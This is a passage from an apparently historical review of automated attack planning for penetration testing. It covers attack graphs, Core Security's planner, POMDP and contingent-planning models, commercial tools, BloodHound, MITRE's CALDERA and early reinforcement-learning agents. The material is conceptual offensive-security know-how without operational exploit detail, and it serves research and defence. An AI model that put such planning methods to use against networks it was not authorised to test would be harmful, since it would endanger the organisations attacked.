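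Size also affected the planner, because Metric-FF writes out every possible version of every action before searching. One action in the office model involved nine things (a document, a person, two computers and so on). With three candidates for each, that makes 3⁹, or 19,683, versions. Boddy and colleagues split this action into two smaller ones, involving five and six things, which reduces the total to 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972. With changes like this, the planner could handle an office with 231 objects in under three minutes. They acknowledge that they adjusted their single model extensively by hand, so the speeds may not carry over to other models.

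### The Core Security model

Core Security applied the same technique to outside attackers. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes a model first presented in 2010, the year the company began selling a product that used it. Each action in the model is an exploit from the company's own penetration testing tool, and there are no people or rooms. To use an exploit, the attacker must control a machine that can connect to the target, and the target must be running the right software on the right version of the right operating system. The attacker then controls the target, and the clock advances by the exploit's average running time.

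The tool had about 700 exploits in March 2010, and almost 300 of them worked from one machine against another. Many worked on several operating systems and needed a separate action for each, so the planner had about 1,800 actions. A converter turned the tool's records of the network into PDDL, and the planner returned a plan. The tool then carried out the plan on test networks, which was further than most planning research of the time went.

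The planner found an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. When the attacker had to work through twenty machines in a row, the plan had more than sixty steps, but finding it took no more memory than finding a short one. In another test, the planner took under six seconds to find a way to capture half the machines in a network of 200. The simulated networks were more uniform than most real ones, because they contained only four types of machine, with small random differences between the servers.

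The model did not cover gathering information about the network, so the tool had to do that before planning began. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues left planning with incomplete knowledge to future work. They also note that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail, and a plan reaches its goal only if every action in it succeeds.

### Why the Core model reduces to a shortest path

Hoffmann later showed that the planning in this model was much simpler than it looked. His survey lists five assumptions behind it:

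1. The attacker knows which machines connect to which.
2. The attacker knows what every machine is running.
3. No action changes the connections or the software.
4. The attacker never loses anything they have gained (the monotonic assumption).
5. Every action is a hop, which requires control of one machine and gives control of another.

Because the connections and software are known and fixed, a program can check almost all the preconditions in advance and discard the exploits that would not work. Each remaining exploit has only one requirement that can change during the attack, which is control of the machine it starts from. The problem can then be drawn as a map in which machines are points and exploits are one-way roads. The length of each road combines the exploit's running time with how often it has worked on similar machines. If the attacker has one target, the best attack by this measure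 is the shortest route to it, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook method from the 1950s, finds quickly. Phillips and Swiler had also searched for shortest paths in 1998, but their map had a point for every stage of the attack, while this one needs only a point for every machine.

The last assumption is important because it lets a single road represent a step. In the example network of machines A, B and C, an attacker who controls B can read the password and log in to C, so a road from B to C represents this step well enough. Suppose instead that B had no connection to C, and that an attacker could capture B without first capturing A. The step would then require both control of A and the password from B, and no single road could represent it.

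Lucangeli Obes and colleagues wrote that their approach did not need the monotonic assumption, because the planner does the searching. Metric-FF can handle actions that take something away, but none of the exploits in the published model does so, and a planner can't account for crashes that aren't in its model.

In a 2015 talk, Hoffmann gave practical reasons for Core Security's use of a planner. An existing planner was quicker and cheaper than writing a new program, it could produce several attacks instead of one, and the company could later add more complicated actions without replacing it. With many targets, finding the optimal attack also becomes much harder than finding a shortest path.

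Boddy and colleagues' modeled office had richer actions, and planning an attack on it could not be reduced to finding a route on a map, but computing a plan still took only seconds. In both models, then, choosing the steps of an attack took little computation when the attacker had full information. The next researchers dropped the second assumption, that the attacker knows what every machine is running.

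### Planning when the software is unknown

Even a network's owner seldom has all this information. The layout changes rarely and is easy to record, but employees install and update software on their own machines. In *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013, presented at a workshop in 2011), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann ask: "Do your IT guys know everything that goes on inside your computer?"

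Core's product scanned everything first and then gave the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine. The scans took time and generated network traffic. They also left some uncertainty, which the planner did not account for.

A simple remedy is to give each exploit a probability of success. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013), a thesis finished in 2012, describes a planner that does this and could handle up to 1,000 machines. But the planner treated the chances of different exploits as independent, and they often aren't. Whatever makes one exploit fail, such as a protection mechanism on the target, may defeat others too. Sarraute and his co-authors therefore moved the uncertainty from the exploits to the machines. In their model, the target's configuration determines whether an exploit works, and the attacker is uncertain only because they can't see that configuration.

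In 2012, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, presented the full version of this model as a POMDP. Its main parts are:

- States: for each machine, whether the attacker controls it or can reach it, what software it is running, and whether anything has crashed. One extra state means that the attacker has given up.
- Actions: scans, exploits and giving up.
- Observations: the result of a scan, or whether an exploit succeeded.
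- Rewards: the value of a newly captured machine, minus costs for the time an action takes and for the risk of detection.
- Initial belief: a probability for every state before the attack begins.

A POMDP also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each observation is. Here these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because the target's configuration determines the outcome of each action. The solution is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the attacker has done and seen so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

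After each action the attacker updates the belief with Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the probability of state s before action a, then after observation o the probability of state s′ is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Since the configuration determines the outcome of each action, the attacker updates its beliefs by ruling out the configurations that don't fit the observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose there are eight equally likely configurations, and an exploit would work on only one of them. If it fails, the attacker rules that one out, and the probability of each of the other seven rises from 1/8 to 1/7. Trying the same exploit again would teach the attacker nothing.

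### When should the attacker give up?

The 2012 paper works through an example with one target machine and two exploits, each aimed at a different program. Both exploits fail if a certain protection mechanism is on. Each program can be absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, and the protection can be on or off, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. The reward is 100 for capturing the machine and −10 for each scan or exploit, and the risk of detection is set to zero.

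Suppose a scan has shown that the first program is present. The second exploit then has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is:

100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10

This is worth trying. But suppose the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails. The failure makes it more likely that the protection is on, and the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%:

100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5

The attacker should now give up on this machine and try something else. With these numbers, an exploit is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 10%.

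A classical planner can't produce this behaviour, because it fixes the whole sequence in advance and assumes each step will work. The POMDP also accounts for whether a scan is worthwhile. In an example from the 2011 paper, the target probably runs one particular operating system. The best policy is to make one quick check and then immediately try the exploit for that system, because a scan to confirm the operating system would not provide enough useful information to justify running it. Sarraute and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method could mix scans and exploits in this way.

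### How the number of states grows

The problem becomes difficult with more than one machine, because a network of |M| machines that can each be in |C| conditions has |C|^|M| possible states. In the worked example, each machine can be in 19 conditions, the 18 configurations plus "controlled by the attacker".

| Machines | States with 19 conditions per machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 361 |
| 3 | 6,859 |
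| 6 | about 47 million |
| 10 | about 6.1 trillion |

A belief assigns a probability to each of these states, and a solver has to find good actions for many different beliefs. In the 2011 experiments, the solver ran out of memory while reading a problem far smaller than the one at the bottom of the table. That problem had eight machines with only three conditions each, which gave 6,562 states.

In attack graphs, this kind of growth came from the combinations of things an attacker might have gained, and the monotonic assumption stopped it. In the POMDP, most of the growth comes from the combinations of things the attacker doesn't know, so even an attacker who never loses access has to consider every possible configuration of the machines ahead.

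Part of the problem was how Sarraute and colleagues represented the model. Their program listed every state separately, although they assumed that each machine's software changes independently of the others. They point out that some solvers can exploit this kind of structure, and that they had not tried one. So the 47 million states show that the simplest approach fails, but a better one might have solved larger problems.

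### Dividing the network

The team chose to divide the problem. Six separate machines with 19 conditions each have only 6 × 19 = 114 states between them, so a solver can deal with each machine quickly. The difficulty is to combine the answers, which their method does at four levels:

1. It splits the network into parts that connect to one another like the branches of a tree, so that there is only one way into each part.
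2. Within each part, it compares the possible paths to the valuable machines.
3. Within each group of directly connected machines, it chooses which one to attack first. Once the attacker controls that machine, no firewall protects the others in the group.
4. It solves a small POMDP for each single machine.

The method passes values backwards through the network. A machine that has little value itself but leads to a valuable database receives part of the database's value, which justifies higher costs in attacking it. The method's approximations are pessimistic and never overstate what an attack is worth.

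The test network had three areas separated by firewalls and two valuable machines, and 50 days had passed since the last penetration test. On networks of up to six machines, the team could also solve the undivided POMDP. (Hoffmann recalled in his 2015 survey that this was infeasible beyond one machine, but the 2012 paper reports results for six.) The divided method produced attacks worth 1.96% less on average than the undivided solution, and 14.1% less in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the divided method took less than 37 seconds.

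These are good results, but the comparison stops at six machines, where the average loss had risen to 4.37%. Nobody could measure the loss at 100 machines, because nobody could solve the undivided problem. The results probably also benefited from the assumption that machines are independent. In a real organisation, machines often resemble one another, so an attacker can learn something about a machine's neighbours when an exploit fails on it. A method that solves each machine separately can't use that information. The team had also not yet compared their attacks with those of Core's existing product, so it was unclear how much better the POMDP was in practice.

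Division had made the computation manageable on paper. Hoffmann's survey still described the source of the initial belief as "wide open".

### Where do the probabilities come from?

In the experiments, the initial belief came from a simple model of software updates. It assumes that the last penetration test revealed exactly what every machine was running. Each day, a program may stay the same or move to a newer version, with fixed probabilities. If v₀ lists the probabilities of the versions on the day of the test and the matrix U describes one day of change, then after t days the probabilities are:

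vₜ = Uᵗv₀

In the worked example, the protection mechanism is off at the last test, and 30 days later the chance that it is on exceeds 70%. A daily chance of about 4% of being switched on would produce this if nobody switches it off again, because 1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71.

In 2011 the team noticed that problems in the model were easy to solve soon after a test, became hard as the weeks passed, and then became easy again. Little uncertainty remains at that point because, in the model, almost every program eventually reaches its latest version. Real networks contain old machines that nobody updates, so I doubt that the second easy period exists outside the model.

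The larger weakness is that the daily probabilities were expert estimates. The 2012 version added a rule that programs must be compatible with one another, but Sarraute and colleagues still called it unrealistic. Small errors can change what the policy recommends. In their example, an exploit is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 10%, so if the true chance is 9% and the model gives 20%, the policy recommends an attack that isn't worthwhile.

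This model also suits only a company that tests its own network regularly, because an intruder has no report from last month's test. Hoffmann wrote that the initial belief should ideally capture what real hackers know, and that different kinds of hackers know different things. He thought standard scan results were a promising place to start. But a scan records how a machine responds, and someone still has to judge how likely each explanation for those responses is.

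Even the POMDP attacker starts with a large advantage, because the 2012 model assumes the attacker knows the network's layout and firewall rules. In the example network, the attacker knows how machines A, B and C connect and is uncertain only about how to get into each. An outsider would have to discover the connections too. Hoffmann recommended keeping the assumption because probabilities for whole network layouts would be even harder to write down and compute with.

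### Two compromises

Researchers looked for models that would need less information than a POMDP but still allow for some uncertainty. One is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the attacker can always see the current state but can't be sure what an action will do. In an MDP, an exploit that actually works only on certain configurations has, say, a 30% chance of working on any machine that looks similar. Core Security already had these probabilities because it kept statistics on how often each exploit succeeded.

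Hoffmann identified two flaws in this. First, the attacker no longer learns from failure. In the worked example, the second exploit would keep its 20% chance after the first had failed, and the attacker would go ahead when they ought to give up. Second, any exploit eventually succeeds if the attacker keeps repeating it. An exploit with a 30% chance would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, even on a machine where it can't work. Hoffmann's solution allowed each exploit only once per machine. He called the simplest version the Canadian Hacker Problem, after an older puzzle about a traveller who finds some roads blocked.

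His survey arranges all these models by what the attacker doesn't know and by what actions can do. This is how the field stood in 2015:

| The attacker is uncertain about | Actions are hops between machines | Actions never take anything away | Actions can have any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Core Security's model | Attack graphs with the monotonic assumption | The office model of Boddy and colleagues |
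| Whether an exploit will work | The Canadian Hacker Problem | A 2014 proposal by Durkota and Lisý | No attack model yet |
| What each machine is running | An extension of Core's model, described but not built | No attack model yet | The POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues, in which failed exploits can crash a machine |

Hoffmann noted that the arrangement had no place for an attacker who has a list of possibilities but no probabilities. *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, helped to fill this gap by replacing the initial belief with a set of configurations that the attacker considers possible. Contingent planning needs only a goal, without probabilities or rewards, and produces a tree of actions with a branch for each thing the attacker might observe. An ordinary contingent plan must reach the goal in every possible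 case, but some networks have configurations in which no attack can succeed, so the researchers had to adapt an existing planner.

In tests on data from two organisations' networks, including real vulnerabilities found by a scan, the planner produced attack plans for both networks. On smaller samples of the same data, it was many orders of magnitude faster than a POMDP solver, but its attacks were of lower quality.

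Without probabilities, a planner can't judge whether an exploit is worth trying. In the worked example, the POMDP attacker stops because the second exploit's chance of success drops from 20% to 5% after the first one fails. A contingent planner records only that the second exploit might succeed, both before and after that failure, so it can't take the drop into account.

Shmaryahu and colleagues gave up the probabilities because they considered the 2012 update model crude and thought it unclear how anyone could obtain a reliable initial belief. They also say that people are notoriously bad at putting numbers on the value of different machines, and that the choice of numbers can change the results unpredictably. Hoffmann co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a criticism of his own work, and I find it more convincing for that reason.

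### Hoffmann's "AI-complete" judgement

According to Hoffmann, people at Core Security thought the ideal tool would find the attacks a real attacker would attempt. Taken literally, this means simulating a human hacker. Hoffmann gave this challenge the name "Turing Test++" and the slogan "Hacking, not Talking!" in a 2015 talk.

Researchers had already tried to automate the conversations in which an attacker deceives people. Hoffmann cites a 2009 project that connected a simple chatbot to Facebook for this purpose. But he thought even a purely technical attack was arguably "AI-complete", because tasks such as guessing passwords require common sense.

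He did not try to prove this claim, which he made to set the full problem aside. The rest of the survey covers the parts that existing planning methods could handle. It leaves out defenders who respond to an attack because, he explained, modeling the attacker's side was hard enough. In 2011 he and his co-authors had made a similar concession about the POMDP, writing that an ideal attacker would keep learning which configurations are common, and that a defender who fights back turns the problem into a game.

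The difficulty of choosing the initial belief gives the judgement some support, although an intruder need not imitate a human hacker. Even with one machine and two exploits, the right decision depended on how likely certain software was to be present, and the team had to ask experts for that estimate. A human tester can make such guesses from experience of other networks, which a faster solver would not have supplied. The planning research therefore suggests that automated intruders were short of background knowledge as well as computing power.

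The less an attacker loses from a failed attempt, the less accurate that knowledge has to be. In the worked example, each attempt costs 10 and the machine is worth 100, so the attacker must choose carefully. If an attempt cost 1, the exploit with a 5% chance of success would gain the attacker 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4 on average, so it would be worth trying.

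## Why did the tools stay limited in practice?

By 2010, a program could map the routes through a large network in minutes, and a planner could turn a route into a list of exploits in seconds. Companies sold such programs for two decades, but none became an automated intruder, partly because most customers wanted something else and partly because people had to keep describing the network and its flaws to the program.

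### The upkeep problem

An attack graph program depended on its library of attack steps and its description of the network, and people had to keep both current. The attack graph patent from Sandia National Laboratories describes a configuration file that people can update as the system changes.

Lippmann and colleagues, who developed NetSPA, left the best record of this problem. They had expected public vulnerability databases to supply the requirements and effects of each flaw, but found that entries often lacked details and that websites sometimes disagreed about which versions of a program a flaw affected. So they reduced each flaw's description to two labels. One recorded whether an attacker could use the flaw from another machine or only from the same one. The other recorded what the attacker gained, such as an ordinary user's access, an administrator's access, or the ability to disable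 a service.

With a tool that collected the relevant text, an expert could label 90 to 100 flaws a day, so 1,000 flaws would take one person about two weeks, and every site could use the same labels. The labels also needed revision, because many flaws that at first seemed only to let an attacker disable a service later turned out to give full control. The team then trained a classifier on 215 flaws that experts had labeled. On examples held back from training, it correctly identified where an attack could start nearly every time and what the attacker gained more than 90% of the time.

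By 2005, labeling was therefore a manageable amount of work if two rough labels were enough. That was enough for a map, but a program that launches exploits needs far more detail. In the model that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues built for Core Security, half the object types only described operating systems, down to the edition and service pack, and the file of actions had up to 28,000 lines. Core could generate this file automatically because its penetration testing tool already recorded what each exploit required.

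Accurate information about the particular network was harder to get. When Lippmann and colleagues checked one part of their own network, the scanner reported version numbers for only about 30% of open ports, the points at which a machine accepts connections. Version numbers often stayed the same after a patch, so they could not be used to tell safe machines from vulnerable ones. Administrators commonly allowed only scans that could do no damage, and these relied mainly on version numbers, which led to false alarms.

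Scans also missed some connections. A firewall may admit traffic from one outside address and block everything else, and a scanner at any other address will not find the opening. NetSPA found such openings by reading the firewalls' rule files, but in 2005 it could read files from only two makes of firewall and from no routers. An administrator had to type in how the parts of the network were connected.

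Researchers at George Mason University had the same needs for their approach, topological vulnerability analysis, which combined scan results, firewall rules and a database of exploits into an attack graph. Two of the developers, Noel and Jajodia, acknowledge in InformIT's book chapter *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* that the results are "only as complete as the input model". Somebody had to fill the exploit database beforehand and keep the graph current as the network's vulnerabilities changed. Noel and Jajodia add that a more detailed model is more faithful to the network but harder to manage.

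Recent papers still report the problem. Prapty, Kundu and Iyengar (2024), in *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation*, write that traditional methods involve expert knowledge and manual curation. *CVE2AP* (2026) says that most planning approaches still assume that people write the attack model by hand. Both papers present language models as the remedy, so their authors have a reason to stress the difficulty. NetSPA's developers had no such reason, and they described much of the same difficulty twenty years earlier.

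### Trials on working networks

The maps could still be useful when the data was bad. Lippmann and colleagues tried NetSPA on one military network and two at their own laboratory. The scanners typically reported flaws on hundreds of computers. Where the team also had the firewall rules, NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten machines that an outsider would need as stepping stones. People then inspected these machines by hand and found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches, and reported flaws that did not exist.

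Errors in the data were tolerable because people inspected the results. An administrator can check ten machines in about a day and discard the false alarms. A program that acted directly on the same map would have attacked nonexistent flaws, and it could not have worked out from the map why the attacks failed.

The administrators set conditions before allowing any test. Because an attack graph of a real network shows an intruder how to break in, they wanted the team to generate it on site, in a physically protected area, and preferably on a computer with no network connection. They did not let the team release graphs of real networks, and the published account of all three trials is a short summary that the host organisations had approved.

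### What companies sold

Government money paid for much of the early development. George Mason University says its work received an average of more than $1 million a year over seven years. The resulting tool, Cauldron, had reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's incident response centre by March 2008, as Jajodia announced in *Researchers create next-generation software to identify complex cyber network attacks* (2008). It went on general sale the following year. Prices ranged from $15,000 for up to four subnets (sections of a network) to several hundred thousand dollars for larger networks, according to Dark Reading's *NSA-Funded 'Cauldron' Tool Goes Commercial*.

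Ivan Arce, Core Security's chief technology officer, told Dark Reading that the scanner data behind Cauldron was "purely theoretical", and that Cauldron's quality depended on its inputs and on how realistic its model was. Arce's company sold a competing product, but Cauldron's developers conceded much the same in their chapter.

NetSPA made less commercial progress. In May 2008, MIT students won $10,000 for a business plan to sell it through a proposed company called CyberAnalytix. That August, nearly three years after the field trials, MIT News still described NetSPA as a tool under development. Noel's 2018 survey, *A Review of Graph Approaches to Network Security Analytics*, cites company websites for Skybox and RedSeal, but only a May 2008 news article for CyberAnalytix.

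Skybox and RedSeal lasted much longer. Skybox began in 2002 and released an attack simulation engine in 2004. *One chapter has closed* (2025), an account by a former business partner, calls it the first commercial engine of its kind. In 2006 Skybox added a product for managing firewall policy, in response to new rules on financial reporting and payment cards. The partner recalls that security and compliance teams needed a tool to review firewall rules, remove redundant ones and monitor changes. By the end, attack simulation was one of four main modules, and the other three dealt with firewalls, network models and planned changes. The partner says the simulation typically cut the list of flaws that needed action to 1% of its original length.

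Skybox Security raised more than $330 million and earned over half a billion dollars in revenue before it closed in February 2025, according to CTech's *The fall of Skybox Security*. SecurityWeek's *Skybox Security Shuts Down, Lays Off Entire Workforce* reports that about 300 people lost their jobs. The company blamed "ongoing financial challenges", while CTech points to a shrinking customer base and a failed attempt to move the product online. Neither explanation mentions the quality of the attack simulation, so the closure is weak evidence about the technology.

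RedSeal, which dates from 2004, reads the settings of firewalls, routers and other devices, maps what can reach what, and uses scan data to rank the exposed flaws. Its finances are private, but BTW Media's *A seven-million-dollar line in the veterans' ledger* reconstructs part of them from public records of US government contracts. Contracts naming the product total roughly $160 million since 2012, with no growth trend after 2019. The State Department paid $5.37 million for one year from 2021, then about $5.32 million a year for the next three. BTW Media infers that agencies renew because their compliance paperwork depends on RedSeal's map.

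In 2019 the private equity firm STG took a 70% stake in RedSeal. Reuters' *Private equity firm STG takes 70 percent stake in cybersecurity firm RedSeal* (2019) valued the deal at about $70 million, which implies that the whole company was worth around $100 million. Investors had put $142 million into RedSeal, according to BTW Media. RedSeal was still announcing new features in 2026, according to STG, its owner.

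Core Security came closest to selling an automated attacker. Its Core Insight Enterprise, released in December 2010, calculated likely attack paths to a machine the customer wanted to protect and launched real exploits to see which paths worked. Network Computing's *Core Security Offers Enterprise-Level Automated Pen Testing* (2010) gives a starting price of $150,000 for up to 10,000 targets. The product could import the network's layout and scan results from other software, so it did not have to discover everything itself. One early user ran about ten times as many tests as before, but said it would "never take away the manual process" entirely.

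Core's trial version went to more than a dozen Fortune 500 companies and to US government agencies, according to Core Security's *CORE INSIGHT give customers visibility into their security standings* (2010). But an analyst at the research firm Gartner told Network Computing that success depended on reaching security officers, executives and auditors as well as Core's highly technical users. By the third version, Core Security (2013) was promoting a single console for managing security risk, with penetration testing as one of several functions.

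### Mapping accounts instead of flaws

A different kind of attack graph spread much further. Most large organisations that use Windows record their accounts, computers and groups in a central directory called Active Directory. In 2016 three penetration testers released BloodHound, a free program that collects this information and draws a graph of who can control what. The nodes are accounts, computers and groups, and the edges are relationships between them, such as group membership, administrator rights over a computer, or being currently logged in to it. A path from an ordinary employee's account to a senior administrator's shows how an intruder could use legitimate access to move from one to the other.

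In the example network, an identity map would show a step like the one from B to C if C's administrator were logged in to B. But it would leave out the flaws that let the attacker into A and B.

The idea predates BloodHound. In 2009, Microsoft researchers published a paper on using attack graphs against intruders who capture one account after another. Several companies now sell attack path management, which continuously repeats the mapping and looks for choke points, where administrators can close many paths with one change. BTW Media reports that Microsoft includes this kind of analysis in one of its standard business licences at no extra charge, which puts further pressure on RedSeal.

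The program most likely succeeded because it can collect its own input. One directory holds much of the information, in the same format at every organisation, and the types of relationship change slowly. New software flaws do not require new rules. The map still goes out of date as people log in and out, but collecting the data again takes little work.

This comparison is the best available test of the upkeep explanation, because BloodHound's graph is otherwise much like the earlier ones. It isn't a clean test, because BloodHound was free while Cauldron and RedSeal were expensive, and because real intruders were increasingly relying on ordinary system functions and stolen accounts. BloodHound also only showed the possible paths, so a person still had to choose one and carry out the steps.

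### What CALDERA's developers learned from live machines

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, built CALDERA, a program that did carry out the steps. It automates adversary emulation, which means imitating real attackers' known behaviour on live machines to test defences. Its actions come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders have done in reported attacks.

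*Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2018) explains why earlier planning methods did not suit this job. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A program that scans a machine for known flaws doesn't know which it will find, but it has the full list of flaws in its toolkit and can prepare for each result. A program that collects the passwords stored on a captured machine has no such list, and may find unknown accounts on unknown machines. The paper calls this unbounded uncertainty.

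The POMDP and contingent planners could not represent an attacker discovering a new machine during an attack, because they needed a list of every possible configuration before the attack began. An attacker who has just captured machine B and does not know that machine C exists cannot list C's possible configurations or assign probabilities to them.

The MITRE team first tried to fill in missing information about the network by guessing. Their program made up a network that fitted the information it had so far, planned an attack on it, and recorded the best first action. It did this many times and took the action that was best most often. In simple simulations, this beat both a fixed sequence of actions and a program that did not plan ahead. The method was impractical for the real system, where a single running process had 15 properties to guess and the program would also have had to guess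 the number of processes.

The version they put into CALDERA made no guesses about the whole network. It considered every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, gave each a score, carried out only the first action of the best sequence, and then looked at the result and planned again. If R(aᵢ) is the value of the action in position i, the score of a sequence of n actions is:

S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

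An action worth 12 adds 12 to the score if it comes first, 6 if it comes second and 4 if it comes third, so the program gives higher scores to plans that achieve something valuable early.

With this method CALDERA took full control of the team's laboratory networks, although Miller and colleagues had not run rigorous trials. They also report that the work "blows up combinatorially" as plans get longer and the model gets larger. If ten actions are possible at every point, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. CALDERA took some shortcuts, such as exploring only one of any two actions with the same effect, but these did not remove the problem. Core's planner had found plans of more than sixty steps, but it began with a complete list of machines.

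CALDERA's users did not have to describe their network, which Miller and colleagues considered nearly impossible for defenders to do fully. People still supplied a great deal:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Getting the first foothold | People, since CALDERA began after the break-in |
| Describing each technique's requirements and effects, and writing the code to perform it | People |
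| Setting the value of each type of action | People |
| Describing how Windows networks are generally organised | People, in a model built into the program |
| Finding the machines and accounts on a particular network | CALDERA |
| Choosing the next action, performing it and recording the result | CALDERA |
| Exploiting flaws in software | Outside CALDERA's scope |

CALDERA's built-in model of how Windows networks are structured is easy to overlook. InfoconDB's *CALDERA*, a summary of a conference talk, mentions the model but also describes the tool as needing "zero prior knowledge" of the network. CALDERA excluded software exploits, according to MITRE's description of the project, so the team did not have to describe each new flaw. The monotonic assumption remained, because no action in the model took anything away from the attacker.

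CALDERA also had no good way to pursue a particular target. It chose the actions it scored highest, and Miller and colleagues write that directing it at a specific machine would take a lot of manual analysis. An organisation that wanted to know whether an intruder could reach its database would still have needed an expert.

Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) describe the project as a mature platform with an extensible planning system. By 2026 it had become Apache Caldera's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, which organisations use to test defences, train defenders and assist human testers. But the project was unusual. *HARMer*'s 2020 review of the field found that only a few planning methods had gone into automated attackers, while researchers had tested others in isolation and away from real networks.

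### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Attack planners left the discovery of flaws to people, but other researchers were automating it. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems competed without human help. Each system searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, wrote exploits for them and repaired its own copies of the programs. The organisers had written the programs for a simplified operating system, and the contest did not involve finding a route through a company's network.

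The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure. Much of the early interest came from military and offensive security organisations, but the company decided to help businesses protect their own software, according to *From DARPA to Enterprise*. The contest shows that programs could find some new flaws on their own by 2016, but it provides little evidence about whether they could plan an intrusion.

### Rival explanations

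Vendors sold maps to defenders for two decades, and the identity version is now a standard product, so the field as a whole did not completely stall. But no program appeared that could start with little knowledge of an ordinary organisation's network and carry an attack through to a chosen target.

Model upkeep is the best documented of the possible reasons. The developers of NetSPA, Cauldron and CALDERA all describe it from experience, even though they had an interest in making their tools look easy to use. The claim that upkeep held the field back is still an inference, and the commercial record partly counts against it. RedSeal has survived, and it now advertises support for more than 2,000 types of device and system, although somebody has to maintain the support for each one. Upkeep made these tools expensive to run, but a business with enough customers could pay for it. An intruder has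 a harder problem, because no administrator hands over the firewall rules. CALDERA would still have had difficulty with unknown accounts even if every flaw had come with a perfect description.

The evidence for weak demand is mixed. Network Computing called Core's market "limited", RedSeal's government sales stopped growing, and Skybox failed. But Skybox's revenue shows that many organisations would pay for a model of their network. They mostly used it to manage firewalls, satisfy auditors and decide what to patch, and none of those jobs requires a program that can complete an attack on its own. This probably discouraged companies from building one, although no company in this history gives that as its reason.

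Legal and operational caution affected research. The restrictions on NetSPA's trials are documented, as is the administrators' preference for scans that could not cause damage. Lippmann and colleagues also warned that human attack exercises can disrupt a network, and offered their map as a safer alternative. But caution did not rule out live attacks, since Core's customers paid for software that launched real exploits on their own systems. Caution probably had a larger effect on evidence, because researchers who could not publish real attack graphs could not check one another's results on the same network.

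Miller and colleagues argue that industry and academic researchers were too far apart. They say industry built tools without much theory, academics developed theory without acting on real machines, and neither side seemed to have recognised what made the problem hard. They were arguing for their own approach, which combined the two, but *HARMer*'s review supports their complaint about academic work.

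The teams appear to have had no shared benchmark, judging by how they tested their work. MulVAL, NetSPA, Core's planner and CALDERA each ran on networks that their own developers had built or had private access to. The 2008 planning competition included a cybersecurity problem, but it gave the planners complete information. Nobody could therefore measure whether automated intruders were improving from year to year. A simulator gave researchers a network that they could share and attack as often as they liked, which suited reinforcement learning because it needed thousands of attempts.

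## Why did reinforcement learning agents stay in simulators?

Reinforcement learning seemed to remove the need for people to describe what every exploit does and keep those descriptions up to date. An agent needs a list of actions, a way to record what it knows and a reward, and it learns what the actions do by taking them. Schwartz argued that when new exploits appeared, people would only have to add them to the list and "leave the modelling to the agent".

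The agent also needs to practise, which is slow on real computers. Schwartz tested two virtual machines (complete computers that run as software inside another computer) and measured about four scans a second and three to five seconds for each exploit. A simulator on the same laptop handled between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second. In one experiment, an agent made about 241,000 practice attacks in two minutes. A complete attack on that network took at least three exploits, so the same practice on virtual machines would have taken at least 25 days.

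But the simulator brought back much of the work that learning was meant to remove, because somebody had to write the rules for how the simulated network responds. In Schwartz's simulator, an exploit works with a fixed probability if the attacker can reach the target, the target runs the service the exploit attacks, and the firewall lets the traffic through. A planner's action model contains much the same information. The agent never sees the simulator's rules, but everything it learns comes from them, including any mistakes they contain.

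### The first agents

Schwartz built the simulator, NASim, under the supervision of Hanna Kurniawati. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, describe it as the most widely adopted simulator for this purpose. It has three main parts:

- States: for each machine, whether the agent controls it, whether the agent can reach it, and whether each exploitable service is present, absent or still unknown.
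- Actions: for each machine, one scan and one exploit per service.
- Rewards: the value of any newly captured machine, minus the cost of the action.

With 16 machines and five services, the agent's knowledge of the services alone can have 3⁸⁰ possible states, about 1.5 × 10³⁸. Like the attacker in the POMDP work, the agent knew the network's layout from the start and had to discover only what each machine was running.

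Schwartz used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, the agent adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The number γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, and α, set at 0.1, controls how far one experience moves the estimate.

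Suppose every estimate starts at zero, and capturing the last target earns 10 minus a penalty of 1. The first capture raises the estimate for that exploit to 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the second raises it to 0.9 + 0.1 × (9 − 0.9) = 1.71. The exploit before it earns nothing directly, so its estimate starts to rise only when the agent uses it again and reaches a state where a valuable action is available. The reward therefore takes many attacks to spread back along the route.

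Schwartz compared three versions of the agent. Two kept a table with a separate entry for every state and action the agent had met. One of these usually took the best-known action but sometimes a random one, while the other gave extra weight to actions it had tried less often. The third used a small neural network instead of a table, which can apply what it has learned to similar states.

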